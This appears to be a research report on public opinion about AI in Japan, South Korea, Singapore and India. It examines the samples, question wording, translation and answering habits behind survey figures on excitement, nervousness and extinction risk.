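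Some interviewees also expressed both hope and fear about AI. Those who valued its emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic found a similar overlap for learning, decision-making, saving time and earning a living, though it was weakest for earning a living. Anthropic did not test whether people with high hopes for AI were also more likely to fear extinction.

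### How the categories affect the counts

Catastrophic risk is spread over at least three of Anthropic's categories. Existential risk (6.7%) includes extinction and uncontrollable AI. Malicious use (13.0%) includes biological weapons, but also scams and hacking. Human autonomy (21.9%) includes AI making decisions without oversight, but also people becoming passive. The share who mentioned some catastrophic risk could therefore be anywhere from about 7% (existential risk alone) to 42% (the sum of all three).

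The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, because many worries about autonomy were personal. A student in Japan, for example, felt that Claude was deciding how much the student relied on it, and that even the student's opinions were no longer their own. Other remarks are harder to classify. A South Korean software engineer said, "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself", and wanted people to think about how to prepare. One analyst might classify that as existential risk and another as a call for better governance.

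The 2019 survey's groups are even broader. If the worrying group included "AI takes over", as seems likely, at most 14% of South Koreans and 9% of Indians volunteered that fear. The actual shares must have been lower, since the group also covered milder concerns. Someone who wrote only "robots" would have counted as futuristic, even if they were thinking of a film about robots attacking people.

Coding can also create false differences between countries. Kelley's coders specialised by language and shared notes to stay consistent, while Anthropic relied on Claude for all 70 languages. If Claude were less likely to recognise a fear of losing control when someone expressed it indirectly in Japanese, Japanese users would seem less afraid than they were.

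### Dialogues in which participants vote

Global Dialogues is a series of online discussions run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research lab. About 1,000 people take part in each round. Sessions last about 30 minutes and are available in seven languages, according to *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025).

The discussions take place on Remesh, a platform where participants write a short statement in reply to a question and then vote on what others have written. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes the platform's use with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, explains that participants either say whether they agree with a statement or choose between two statements. Remesh then ranks the statements by consensus, using an algorithm that makes predictions from the votes.

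Voting on statements shows how many participants share an idea that only a few wrote down. A fear of losing control of AI might appear in only 3% of statements, but half the participants might agree with it. After participants have read one another's fears, though, their later statements are weaker evidence of what they would have raised unprompted. Ranking statements by consensus also favours those that nearly everyone can accept, so a strong fear held by a fifth of participants would rank low.

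The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds with more than 6,000 people. It reports that 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies, so at least 21% trusted chatbots without trusting the companies. It also reports that 58% trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 37% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives could. People who agree may be less alarmed about AI gaining power. Banks, describing the first three rounds, instead says that 58% trusted their chatbots and 30% trusted their representatives, so one of the two accounts may have misdescribed the 58% figure.

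The dangers in the summary are social and economic. About 55% expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, and 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. Yet 53% expected AI to improve their community's well-being, and only 23% expected it to make things worse. The summary does not mention extinction or loss of control, but this is weak evidence that participants seldom thought about them, because the organisers choose the topics. AI companies, governments and other partners can also submit questions, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*.

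A separate project with a similar name held much longer discussions with members of the public in Japan, Nigeria and Germany in July and August 2024. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* describes sessions of three and a half or six hours about generative AI in education, public services, or arts and culture. Participants discussed what a desirable future would look like, assessed the risks and proposed measures to reach that future. They had time to develop considered opinions, but the choice of topics left little room to discuss human extinction.

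### Few participants from the four countries

The recruitment company Prolific finds participants for Global Dialogues and sets regional quotas by population. Southeast Asia, for example, has 8.5% of the world's people and gets 8.5% of the places. In regions where participants are hard to find, people from any country in the region can take part, first come, first served. In other regions, Prolific also balances the sample by country and sex.

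*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026), a paper from the project's own team, lists about 55 to 65 countries per round but not the number of participants from each. If every country were represented in proportion to its population, a round of 1,000 people would include about 180 Indians, 15 Japanese, 6 South Koreans and at most one Singaporean. With six South Koreans, one person's answer would change the national result by 17 percentage points. All seven rounds together, with about 7,500 participants, would include only about 50 South Koreans and 5 Singaporeans.

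The real numbers could be quite different, because the samples do not match the world's population closely. Hadfield and Konya measure the match with an index:

index = 1 − ½ × Σ|*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is a country's share of the sample, *q* is its share of the world's population, and Σ sums the differences across all countries. A perfect match scores 1. Global Dialogues averaged 0.60, so about 40% of participants would have to be replaced by people from other countries for the sample to match the world's population.

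Weighting can correct some of this, but it makes the estimates much less precise. Hadfield and Konya calculate that after weighting by country, sex and age, an average round of 1,075 people is only as informative as a random sample of 189. For an even split of opinion, that raises the margin of error from 3 percentage points to about 7. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence reduces the equivalent sample to about 96 people, because so few participants live in the countryside.

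The worldwide results are therefore a poor guide to opinion in any one of the four countries. Most participants trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, but that may not be true in India, where 89% of people told Pew they trusted their country to regulate AI.

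## Who was sampled, and how far the results generalise

A poll describes a whole country only if the people who answered resemble those who did not. Online polls probably come fairly close to this in Japan and South Korea, but in India they cover a small and unusual part of the population. Ipsos has also changed its Indian sample twice since 2021.

### The changing Indian sample

In the 2026 AI Monitor, 79% of Indian respondents were excited about AI products. The Indian sample consisted of 1,000 online interviews with people in NCCS A, the top group in the system that Indian market researchers use to classify households. According to MRUC's *National Consumer Classification System*, the system combines the education of the chief wage earner with the number of items a household has from a list of eleven, including an electricity connection, a ceiling fan, a refrigerator, a car and agricultural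 land.

In a press release (Ipsos, 2026), the head of Ipsos India says the results reflect a "higher socio economic class" and a more urban view. Yet the headline is about what "71% Indians" think, so readers who see only the headline are likely to assume the figure covers the whole country.

The late 2021 wave had about 500 Indian respondents, all online, according to Adgully's *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians*. In September 2022, Ipsos launched IndiaBus, a regular survey that several clients can add questions to. MediaNews4U's *Ipsos unveils IndiaBus Solution* (2022) reports that IndiaBus covers 16 cities and combines face-to-face and online interviews. At the launch, Ipsos manager Vincy Jathanna said the company's global online poll reached only a niche group in India, "from the upper crust of society". IndiaBus was meant to be more representative, and Ipsos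 used it for the AI Monitor from 2023 to 2025.

| AI Monitor wave | Indian sample | Excited | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | About 500, online | – | 71% |
| 2023 | IndiaBus, mostly face to face | 66% | 65% |
| 2024 | IndiaBus, mostly face to face | 63% | – |
| 2025 | IndiaBus, mostly face to face | 65% | 67% |
| 2026 | 1,000, online, NCCS A | 79% | 80% |

The two online samples were the most favourable to AI. Between late 2021 and 2023, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell by 6 points in India but rose by 4 in South Korea and 10 in Japan. The switch to IndiaBus probably lowered the Indian figure.

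The 2026 change also affected Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026), a monthly survey of public concerns. Its April edition, which has the same fieldwork dates as the AI Monitor, does not compare the Indian results with earlier ones because the sample "has switched from mixed methodology to online-only".

The monthly survey gives a rough idea of how much the switch mattered. In the last mixed sample, from late February and early March 2026, Ipsos found that 65% of Indians thought their country was heading in the right direction. A month later, the figure in the online sample was 73%. The 8-point rise is well above the margin of error for the difference, about 3.4 points. Over the same month, the figure did not change in Singapore, rose by 1 point in South Korea and fell by 3 in Japan. The new sample is a more likely explanation for India's rise than a real shift in opinion. The United States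 attacked Iran on 28 February, but a war is unlikely to have made Indians more optimistic. If the sample does explain the rise, affluent Indians who answer online polls are more positive than other urban Indians about their country in general, not only about AI.

None of these samples included villagers. IndiaBus covers classes A, B and C in large cities and three sizes of town, so it also leaves out the poorest urban households.

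### From affluent Indians to all Indian adults

The share of all Indian adults who are excited about AI products depends on how many belong to NCCS A and on what everyone else thinks:

national share = *w* × 79% + (1 − *w*) × *q*

Here *w* is NCCS A's share of Indian adults and *q* is the share of all other Indian adults who are excited. The formula assumes, in the poll's favour, that the 1,000 online respondents represent everyone in NCCS A, including those who would never join a panel.

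Ipsos does not report *w*, so the values in the table are illustrative. When market researchers introduced the classification, the highest of its twelve groups, A1, contained 0.5% of Indian households, according to Research Live (2011). More than half of those households were in the six largest cities. NCCS A is broader than A1 and has probably grown as more families have bought refrigerators and washing machines.

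| Share of adults in NCCS A (*w*) | If 20% of others are excited | If 40% are | If 60% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 44% | 62% |
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 64% |
| 30% | 38% | 52% | 66% |

The national share depends much more on the opinions of people outside NCCS A than on the exact size of NCCS A. In the table, raising *w* by 10 points changes the national share by at most 6 points, while raising *q* by 20 points changes it by at least 14. If NCCS A makes up 20% of adults, a majority of Indian adults are excited only if at least 43% of those outside NCCS A are.

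The earlier samples allow a rough estimate of *q*. In 2025, 65% of the IndiaBus sample were excited. If a third of that sample belonged to class A and 79% of them were excited, then 58% of those in classes B and C were excited. If half the sample belonged to class A, the figure would be 51%. These estimates apply only to towns, and they assume that opinion did not change between 2025 and 2026 and that people answer the same way online and face to face.

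Pew's early 2025 survey is the best check on the national figure for India. It found that 55% of adults were either mainly excited about AI or equally excited and concerned. If 55% is also the national share who are excited about AI products, and the 79% figure represents only 20% of adults (*w*), then 49% of the remaining adults are excited (*q*). The two surveys asked different questions, but a national figure of around half is easier to defend than 79%.

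### Coverage in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Most adults in Japan, South Korea and Singapore use the internet, so online polls miss far fewer people there than in India. Ipsos considers its Japanese and South Korean samples representative of adults under 75, but lists Singapore among the countries whose samples are "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent" than the population. Since Singapore is a city-state, the relevant differences there must be in education and income.

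Ipsos also uses different age limits in each country, surveying people aged 16 to 74 in Japan and South Korea, 21 to 74 in Singapore, and 18 and over in India. The Singaporean results therefore include no teenagers, unlike the Japanese and South Korean ones, but teenagers are too few to change the totals much.

The lack of older respondents matters more, especially in Japan. Suppose people aged 75 and over make up a fifth of Japanese adults and 20% of them are excited about AI products. The share of all adults who are excited would then be 0.8 × 47% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 42%, 5 points below the published figure. Older Japanese people probably are less enthusiastic, since Pew found those aged 50 and over much more likely than younger adults to be mainly concerned about AI.

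Whatever the missing fifth think, the national share must be between 38% (if none of them are excited) and 58% (if all are). For India, where *w* is 20%, the range is 16% to 96%. The range is always as wide as the share of the population that the poll leaves out.

Older people who join online panels may also be unusually comfortable with technology. That could be why, in Morning Consult's ratings, South Koreans aged 65 and over trusted ChatGPT more than any younger group did, although few older South Koreans told Pew they had heard a lot about AI.

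### What a margin of error leaves out

The usual margins of error (4.4 points for 500 people and 3.1 points for 1,000) account only for random sampling error, not for selection bias, which arises when the people who take part differ from those who do not.

In a hypothetical country, 40% of adults are excited about AI, and they are twice as likely as other adults to join an online panel. For every 100 adults, the 40 who are excited count twice and the other 60 count once, so the share of panel members who are excited is 80/140, or 57%. A poll of 1,000 panel members will usually find between 54% and 60%, and a poll of 10,000 between 56% and 58%. Polling more panel members narrows the range around 57% but doesn't correct the overestimate.

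Election pollsters can find such errors by comparing their forecasts with the votes. There is no official count of people who are excited or nervous about AI, so a biased panel could give the same wrong answer for years without anyone noticing.

### What weighting can and cannot repair

Ipsos weights each country's sample to match the adult population in the latest census, but this corrects only part of the error if enthusiasm itself leads people to join a panel.

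Suppose that half of the imaginary country's adults are young and half are old, and that 60% of the young and 20% of the old are excited about AI. The true national share is still 40%. If excited people of any age are twice as likely to join the panel, 75% of its young members and 33% of its old members will be excited. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers the poll's result from 57% to 54%. This removes only 3 points of the 17-point error, because panel members in both groups are still more likely to be excited than others their age.

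Weighting also reduces precision when a sample is very lopsided. Gillespie and colleagues describe the panels in the Melbourne study as representative, but 87% of their Indian respondents had a university degree. If graduates made up 15% of Indian adults, each respondent without a degree would have to count about 6.5 times to correct this. A sample of 1,000 would then be as precise as a simple random sample of about 180, with a margin of error of 7 points. The few non-graduates on an online panel may also be atypical of Indians without degrees.

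Ipsos' 2026 Indian sample left out villagers, and weighting cannot supply their views. Indians who are online also differ in age from those who are offline, which adds to the problem. The market research company Kantar reports in *Why understanding India’s growing middle class is harder than ever before* that most Indians aged 36 to 45 do not use social media regularly.

Quotas have similar limits. They keep the mix of people steady from month to month, which makes trends more reliable, but interviewers can fill a quota with whoever is easiest to find. Each wave also reaches different people, whose opinions vary by chance. This applies to the IndiaBus waves too, although Ipsos states that its quotas for each city make them identical, "with no additional sampling error".

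### Interviewers and online questionnaires

People may give an interviewer more polite or socially approved answers than they would give in private. They might hide a fear that seems foolish or express more confidence in the government than they feel. Online questionnaires are more private, but online panels attract heavy internet users, who tend to be more excited about AI. Both problems could make the public look more positive about AI than it is.

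From 2023 to 2025, Ipsos interviewed most of its Indian respondents face to face and everyone elsewhere online, which complicates comparisons between India and other countries. Bricker (2023), in *World Affairs*, presents an Ipsos survey of 30 countries from September and October 2023 that used these methods. Indians were less worried than respondents in any other country about each of four dangers: autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes and surveillance. Between 54% and 56% of Indians were worried about each, compared with survey averages of 69% to 75%.

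The survey also asked whether people were confident that their government could respond effectively if an AI-based defence system broke free of human control. In India, 70% were confident, the highest share in any country surveyed, compared with 60% in Singapore, 49% in South Korea and 44% in Japan.

Politeness towards an interviewer could have contributed to both results, but it does not fully explain them. In the same survey, 81% of Indians agreed that the digital revolution would destroy democratic freedoms, also the highest share in any country. People are unlikely to give that answer to please an interviewer or to show loyalty to the government.

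In India, 89% of respondents told Pew in 2025 that they trusted India to regulate AI, while Ipsos (2025) reports that 65% trusted their government to do so. Survey mode cannot explain this gap, because both surveys relied mainly on face-to-face interviews.

A pollster would have to randomly assign similar people to an interviewer or an online form to measure how the survey method affects answers. IndiaBus comes close to this, since each wave uses both methods in the same period. However, Ipsos' published results on AI combine the two groups, and the online respondents may have been younger or richer than the others.

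Interviewers for the World Risk Poll used the telephone in Japan and South Korea but visited homes in Singapore, so comparing Japan with South Korea is safer than comparing South Korea with Singapore.

### Ranking the samples

The table ranks the main surveys by how safely their results can be applied to all adults in each country, with 1 the safest. The ranking is based on the samples and, when comparing the two surveys that used random selection, also on how recent they are. It does not reflect question quality.

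| Survey and type of sample | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's Global Attitudes Survey: random selection | 1 | 1 | 1 (from 2026) | 1 |
| World Risk Poll, 2021: random selection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Monitor, 2023–2025, on IndiaBus: quotas, mostly face to face | – | – | – | 3 |
| Other AI Monitor waves, Google's survey, the Melbourne study and Deltapoll: online panels | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
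| Anthropic's interviews and Global Dialogues: volunteers, or very few people per country | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The gap between ranks varies by country. In Japan and South Korea, a good online panel may miss the national figure by several points, but its results are usable as estimates for adults under 75. Results from Singaporean panels need more caution because panel members are better educated or better off than the population as a whole. In India, the second and third ranks are very far apart because only the surveys that used random selection included villages. IndiaBus results apply to better-off townspeople, and those of the 2026 AI Monitor apply only to affluent people online.

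The share of Indians who give no answer changes over time, and Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it leaves out earlier years for some countries, often because those samples were less representative.

Differences between countries can be more reliable than each country's figures. If panels in South Korea and Germany attract the same kinds of people, both will have a similar bias, and comparing them will largely cancel it out. South Korea's 16-point lead over Germany on making extinction risk a global priority is therefore more reliable than South Korea's 56% alone. The same reasoning supports the AI Monitor's finding that South Koreans are more excited about AI products than the Japanese. It does not support India's lead over South Korea in 2026, because Ipsos sampled all classes in South Korea but only the top group in India.

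Better data may come from Gallup's World Poll, which was used to conduct the World Risk Poll. Lau and Nugroho (2026) explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that the World Poll's 2026 edition, in partnership with Microsoft, is measuring awareness, use and opinions of AI in more than 140 countries. They warn that awareness of AI varies so much between countries that a question people find easy in one may confuse people in another.

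## Question wording, translation and answering habits

In the 2026 AI Monitor, 74% of South Koreans agreed that AI products made them excited. A year earlier, 22% had told Pew that they were more excited than concerned about AI. An imperfect sample in South Korea could produce a gap of several points, but not 52, so most of the gap must come from the difference between the questions.

### Three ways to ask about excitement

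| Country | Agree that AI products excite them (AI Monitor, 2026) | Put excitement first, with no "equal" answer (Google's survey, 2025) | More excited than concerned, with an "equal" answer (Pew, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74% | 65% | 22% |
| India | 79% | 69% | 16% |
| Singapore | 61% | 56% | – |
| Japan | 47% | 44% | 16% |

Only the AI Monitor asks about excitement and nervousness separately. Google's and Pew's surveys both made people compare the two, but only Pew's let them answer "equally concerned and excited". This was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed.

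The South Korean results from Google and Pew are compatible if many people with mixed feelings lean towards excitement. In the survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 61% of South Koreans chose "equally". If about 70% of them would choose excitement when forced to pick, the excited share would rise from Pew's 22% to Google's 65%. In Japan, where 55% chose "equally", about half would have to choose excitement to match Google's result. The gap between the two countries is 6 points in Pew's results and 21 points in Google's, mainly because South Koreans with mixed feelings lean more towards excitement.

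The same reasoning does not work for negative feelings. In Pew's survey, 77% of South Koreans and 83% of Japanese were mainly concerned or equally concerned and excited. In the AI Monitor of the same spring, 40% of South Koreans and 29% of Japanese were nervous. "Concerned" is probably the broader word, because someone can be concerned about what AI will do to society without feeling nervous about a translation app.

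### Agreeing, choosing extremes and choosing the middle

A response style is a stable habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question. The review article *Response Styles in Survey Research* lists eight. The best known are acquiescence (agreeing with statements regardless of what they say), extreme answering (choosing the ends of a scale) and middle answering (choosing the midpoint). Some people tend to disagree with statements instead.

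Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, makes people look both more excited and more nervous in the AI Monitor. Extreme answering hardly matters there, because Ipsos adds "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" together, but it can shift average scores like those in the Melbourne study. Acquiescence can't inflate the answers to Pew's question, which has no statement to agree with. However, "equally concerned and excited" is an obvious choice for people who prefer middle options.

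Researchers have repeatedly found that people in Japan and India answer survey questions very differently. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, describes her study of 26 countries, in which the Japanese agreed least, disagreed most and gave the most middle answers, while Indians gave many extreme answers and few middle ones. Tellis and Chandrasekaran (2010), in *Does Culture Matter?*, surveyed 5,569 people in 15 countries and found that the habit of agreeing was strongest in Brazil and India, and the habit of disagreeing in the Netherlands and Japan.

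In *Lost in translation?*, Courtright and Pashupati report similar results from a survey of 20,000 people in ten countries on subjects such as materialism, advertising and lying. Japanese respondents gave significantly fewer extreme answers and more middle ones than others. Brazilians and Mexicans were the most inclined to give extreme answers, followed by a group made up of Indians, Russians and Chinese.

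In Singapore, a bigger problem may be the habit of giving answers that make a good impression. Tellis and Chandrasekaran found this habit strongest in Singapore and Italy. They also compared survey answers with market data and found that response styles led people to overstate their adoption of new products. Singaporeans report high use of AI, but this habit could somewhat inflate that figure, and perhaps also their reported trust in the government to regulate AI.

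These rankings have no separate entry for South Koreans. Courtright and Pashupati warn against assuming regional similarities, because China and Japan differed significantly. Correcting the South Korean results based on Japanese answering habits could therefore make them less accurate.

Studies of Japan also disagree. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Response Styles* (2011), a dissertation on college students in six countries, found that Japanese students chose the midpoint more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Country rankings of answering habits also do not show how many percentage points a habit adds to an answer about AI.

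### Excitement minus nervousness

One simple correction is to subtract the share who are nervous from the share who are excited. In the 2026 AI Monitor, this gives South Korea a net score of 34 (74 − 40), India 16 (79 − 63), Japan 16 (47 − 31) and Singapore 3 (61 − 58). India and Japan have the same net score because India is 32 points higher than Japan on both excitement and nervousness.

If acquiescence adds *a* points to agreement with each statement, and *E* and *N* are the true shares who are excited and nervous, the habit cancels out:

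(*E* + *a*) − (*N* + *a*) = *E* − *N*

However, a stronger habit of agreeing is only one possible reason why India scores higher than Japan on both benefits and risks. Indians might really have stronger hopes and fears about AI, while the Japanese might care less about it either way. Subtracting one score from the other removes this difference along with the effect of the habit, even though people comparing the two publics would want to know about it.

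The habit also cancels out of the net score only if it adds the same number of points to both statements. Suppose instead that 30% of Indian respondents agree with everything and the rest answer sincerely. Then 70% of the sincere respondents would be excited (49/70) and 47% nervous (33/70), for a net score of 23. If 20% of Japanese respondents reject every statement, the others would have a net score of 20 (16/0.8). The tie between the two countries therefore depends on how common each habit is.

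The tie is also recent. In 2023, before Ipsos changed its Indian sample again, the net scores were 8 in India and 28 in Japan.

A tendency to choose neutral answers explains only a small part of Japan's low nervousness about AI. In 2026, 55% of Japanese respondents disagreed that AI products made them nervous and 31% agreed, so 14% neither agreed nor disagreed. Even if all of that 14% were nervous, the total would be 45%, still well below the figures for Singapore and India.

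A habit of disagreeing could account for some of the 55%, but many Japanese who say they are not nervous probably mean it, since Japanese respondents do agree with some statements about AI. In 2023, 65% said that AI products would greatly change their daily lives within three to five years, the highest share in the G7, according to *「AI にワクワクする」を感じている日本人 51％* (2023), a press release from Ipsos' Japanese office.

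### Comparing each answer with a country's own average

Another correction is to compare each of a person's answers with that person's average over many questions. One more agreement from someone who agrees with nearly everything then counts for little. Researchers normally do this for individuals, but national figures can illustrate the method. Ipsos' *A.I.に対する世界の見方 2023* (2023), the Japanese edition of that year's global report, gives each country's level of agreement with ten statements about AI. The last two columns show how far agreement with the statements on excitement and nervousness was above or below the country's average.

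| Country, 2023 | Average agreement with ten statements | Excited, compared with average | Nervous, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 64.0% | +2.0 | −6.0 |
| South Korea | 63.5% | +12.5 | −19.5 |
| Singapore | 62.2% | +2.8 | −9.2 |
| Japan | 42.7% | +8.3 | −19.7 |
| United States | 43.5% | −7.5 | +19.5 |

On this measure, Japan looks much like South Korea. People in both countries were about 20 points less likely to agree that AI made them nervous than to agree with the average statement, and more likely to agree that it made them excited. India's excitement no longer stands out, because between 58% and 67% of Indians agreed with each of the ten statements, including those about understanding AI, trusting companies and being nervous. In Japan, agreement ranged from 23% to 65%. Indians' answers hardly depended on the subject, as with their expectations of aliens and asteroids.

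This correction probably removes some real opinion as well. Five of the ten statements are favourable to AI, four are about knowledge of AI or the changes it brings, and only the one about nervousness is unfavourable. A public that knows and likes AI will therefore agree with most of them even if it has no habit of agreeing. Dislike of AI can likewise lower a country's average. The United States average is almost as low as Japan's, and dislike is the most likely reason, since 63% of Americans agreed that AI made them nervous.

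*Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) notes that researchers recommend this kind of adjustment only for questionnaires that cover many subjects. So a fair baseline for India would come from questions about subjects such as food, sport, neighbours and politics, as well as AI.

### "Excited", "nervous" and "AI" in other languages

Translation may partly explain Japan's low nervousness about AI in 2023. Ipsos' Japanese report for that year renders "makes me nervous" as *iraira saserareru*, which means being irritated or annoyed by something. Someone who feared losing a job to AI but did not find AI annoying could reasonably disagree with the statement. The report's summary has a heading about rising *kinchōkan*, or tension, which is closer to the English.

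The Japanese summary of the 2024 AI Monitor (Ipsos, 2024) instead used *fuan*, which means anxiety or unease. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) likewise reports in English that 31% of Japanese respondents felt "anxious" in 2026. These reports may not use the questionnaires' exact wording, since companies often translate a finished report separately. But if the questionnaire did change between 2023 and 2024, the Japanese figures for those two years are not comparable.

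The results give mixed evidence on whether translation lowered Japan's reported nervousness about AI. In 2023, 23% of Japanese respondents said AI made them nervous, 15 points below Poland, the next-lowest of the 31 countries. An odd translation might produce such a gap. But Japan also ranked last on a statement with no obvious translation problem, with only 43% saying they understood AI well, 10 points below the next-lowest country. Nervousness in Japan rose by 2 points between 2023 and 2024, when the reported wording changed, and by 6 more in the next two years. A change in translation therefore cannot explain most of the increase, unless it hid a fall in nervousness in 2024.

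Ipsos translated "excited" into Japanese as *wakuwaku*, which is also not an exact match. It is an informal word for pleasant anticipation, such as before a trip, without the agitation that "excited" can have in English. The president of Ipsos' Japanese office called the feeling in the 2023 results a vague excitement. Only 19% of Japanese respondents expected AI to improve their jobs, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and the company took this to mean they could not yet picture AI's effects on their lives.

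Translators have to choose between Korean words for "excited" that have quite different tones. *Gidae* means expectation or hopeful anticipation, while *heungbun* suggests arousal or agitation. The South Korean firm Hankook Research summed up its 2025 poll with *gidaegam* (a sense of anticipation) and *uryeo* (concern). If a list of answers used *heungbun* for "excited" and had a separate word for "hopeful", probably few people would choose *heungbun*. That might be why so few South Koreans picked "excited" in Google's survey.

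In Hindi, *utsahit* is closer to "enthusiastic" than to "excited". "Nervous" could be translated as *ghabrahat*, which can suggest panic, or *chinta*, which is ordinary worry. More people will admit to worry than to panic. Pew interviewed Indians in twelve languages, so a single national figure depends on many such translation choices.

The name of the technology also varies. Ipsos' Japanese report uses *jinkō chinō*, the full Japanese term for artificial intelligence, in its statements, while the press release from the same summer uses "AI" in Roman letters. The formal Hindi term, *kritrim buddhimatta*, is much less familiar in conversation than "AI". If interviewers used only the formal term, some Indians who had heard of "AI" might have said they had not.

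Answer options can also differ in strength between languages. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues cite research in which English speakers rated "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87, while Japanese speakers rated the equivalents at 91 and 101. By these ratings, the Japanese word for "good" was stronger than the English "very good", so a mildly positive person in Japan might avoid both Japanese terms.

Using English everywhere would not solve this. The same team randomly assigned students questionnaires in English or their own language and found that answers differed less between countries when the questionnaires were in English, possibly because people who are unsure of a language choose more cautious answers. This probably matters little in Singapore, where English is the main language of education, but it could affect Indians who take online surveys in English.

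### What wording experiments show

The most reliable way to measure how a word affects answers is to randomly give respondents different versions of a question, because the groups then differ only by chance. The Centre for the Governance of AI did this in a survey of 2,000 Americans before ChatGPT existed. It asked some respondents whether they agreed that "AI" should be carefully managed, others about "robots", and the rest about both. Agreement did not differ significantly between the three groups.

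The same survey tested whether people think of different things when they read "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". For nine of ten applications, such as driverless cars and online translation, the term affected how many people said the application used that technology. A translation that brings factory robots to mind could therefore change what people picture when they answer, even if it doesn't affect whether they want careful management.

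In another of its experiments, groups of respondents were asked whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminate in 10, 20 or 50 years, or with no date given. The date made no significant difference, and about a quarter of each group said they did not know. People who have never thought about a question may give their general impression whatever the date. If so, the South Koreans who told Ipsos that a rogue AI was unlikely in 2025 may have been giving a general view of the risk, and fewer of them may fear a later catastrophe than the question's wording implies.

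Estimates of extinction risk seem to be far more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) compares two American surveys on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which had median answers of 1% and 15%. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, so differences between the samples may account for part of the gap, but a fifteenfold difference is hard to explain without the wording.

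AI Impacts argues that people's true estimate of the risk from AI must be well below 15%, because they rate several other dangers as greater. This argument depends on people giving consistent percentages for different dangers, but many people are not used to thinking in probabilities.

Absurd or careless answers are also a problem when few people hold the view being measured. AI Impacts lists three American surveys in which 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents said AI was already smarter than humans. Some of the 22% may have thought the question was about intelligence in the abstract. A result of 5% or 10% on an extinction question could similarly contain a good deal of noise.

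No known poll in Japan, South Korea, Singapore or India has randomly varied the wording of a question about extinction, so any estimate of how much wording affects answers there is a guess based on American data.

### Ways to reduce the problem

Balanced statements are the cheapest remedy for acquiescence. A pollster could ask whether people agree that humans will keep control of AI and, later in the survey, whether they agree that humans will lose it. If 60% agreed with the first statement and 55% with the second, at least 15% would have contradicted themselves. "Excited" and "nervous" don't work as a pair because a person can feel both. Tellis and Chandrasekaran found that negatively worded statements were the least affected by response styles and recommend including them in cross-national surveys.

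Longer scales reduce extreme and middle answers. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues compared surveys of students in 16 countries, including India. Middle answers fell from 21.2% on a five-point scale to 13.2% on a seven-point scale, and extreme answers fell from 28.2% to 23.2%. Some of the fall is automatic, because random answers would land on the midpoint 20% of the time with five points and 14.3% with seven. The students and some of the questions also differed between the surveys. But countries differed less on the seven-point scale in how often students chose the middle or the extremes. Agreement exceeded disagreement by 57.6 percentage points on the five-point scale and 56.9 on the seven-point scale, so longer scales do little to reduce acquiescence.

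Ranking prevents people from agreeing with everything or putting every item in the middle. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues had students choose the best three of seven solutions to a problem at work, and students from countries with similar cultures gave more similar answers than they did on rating scales. A poll could have people choose the three most serious of seven global dangers, including extinction from AI. The results would show which dangers people consider most serious but not how serious they think those dangers are, so a public that fears all seven could give the same answers as one that fears none.

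Changing the question format can also introduce new answering habits. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that when people compared themselves with descriptions of others instead of rating statements, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that value self-reliance. Pollsters would therefore need to check for response styles whichever format they used.

Anchoring vignettes measure how people use a rating scale. Respondents read about a fictional person, such as a clerk who uses a chatbot every day but lies awake once a week worrying about where AI is heading, and rate how nervous that person is. They then rate themselves on the same scale. If Japanese respondents call the clerk "slightly nervous" and Indian respondents say "very nervous", the two groups are using the words differently, and researchers can instead compare people by whether they feel more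 or less nervous than the clerk. The method works only if respondents in both countries understand the story in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they applied to the clerk.

Translations need a separate check. For one of their surveys, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues had one person translate the questions and another translate them back into English without consulting the first. A back-translation of *iraira saserareru* would have produced "irritates me", revealing the mismatch with "nervous". Ipsos could still measure how much the mismatch affects answers by giving half of a Japanese sample that wording and the other half *fuan*. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 6 percentage points between the halves.

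## Does optimism about AI mean discounting extinction risk?

Writers who link Asian optimism about AI to a lack of concern about extinction mostly imply the link by mentioning killer machines in one sentence and Asian enthusiasm in the next.

### Who draws the inference

In the Taipei Times (2026), Mickey Mikitani, the founder of the Japanese technology company Rakuten, listed job losses, inequality and "deadly machines" among the fears behind pessimism about AI, then wrote that Japan showed "marked optimism". His evidence was an Ipsos finding that a quarter of Japanese people felt anxious about AI's effect on their lives, the lowest share among 32 countries. The figure matches Ipsos's 2024 AI Monitor, but the statement in that survey was about AI products. By 2026, the share had risen to 31%. Mikitani's company develops language models and he was arguing against strict regulation, so he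 had an interest in describing the public as relaxed.

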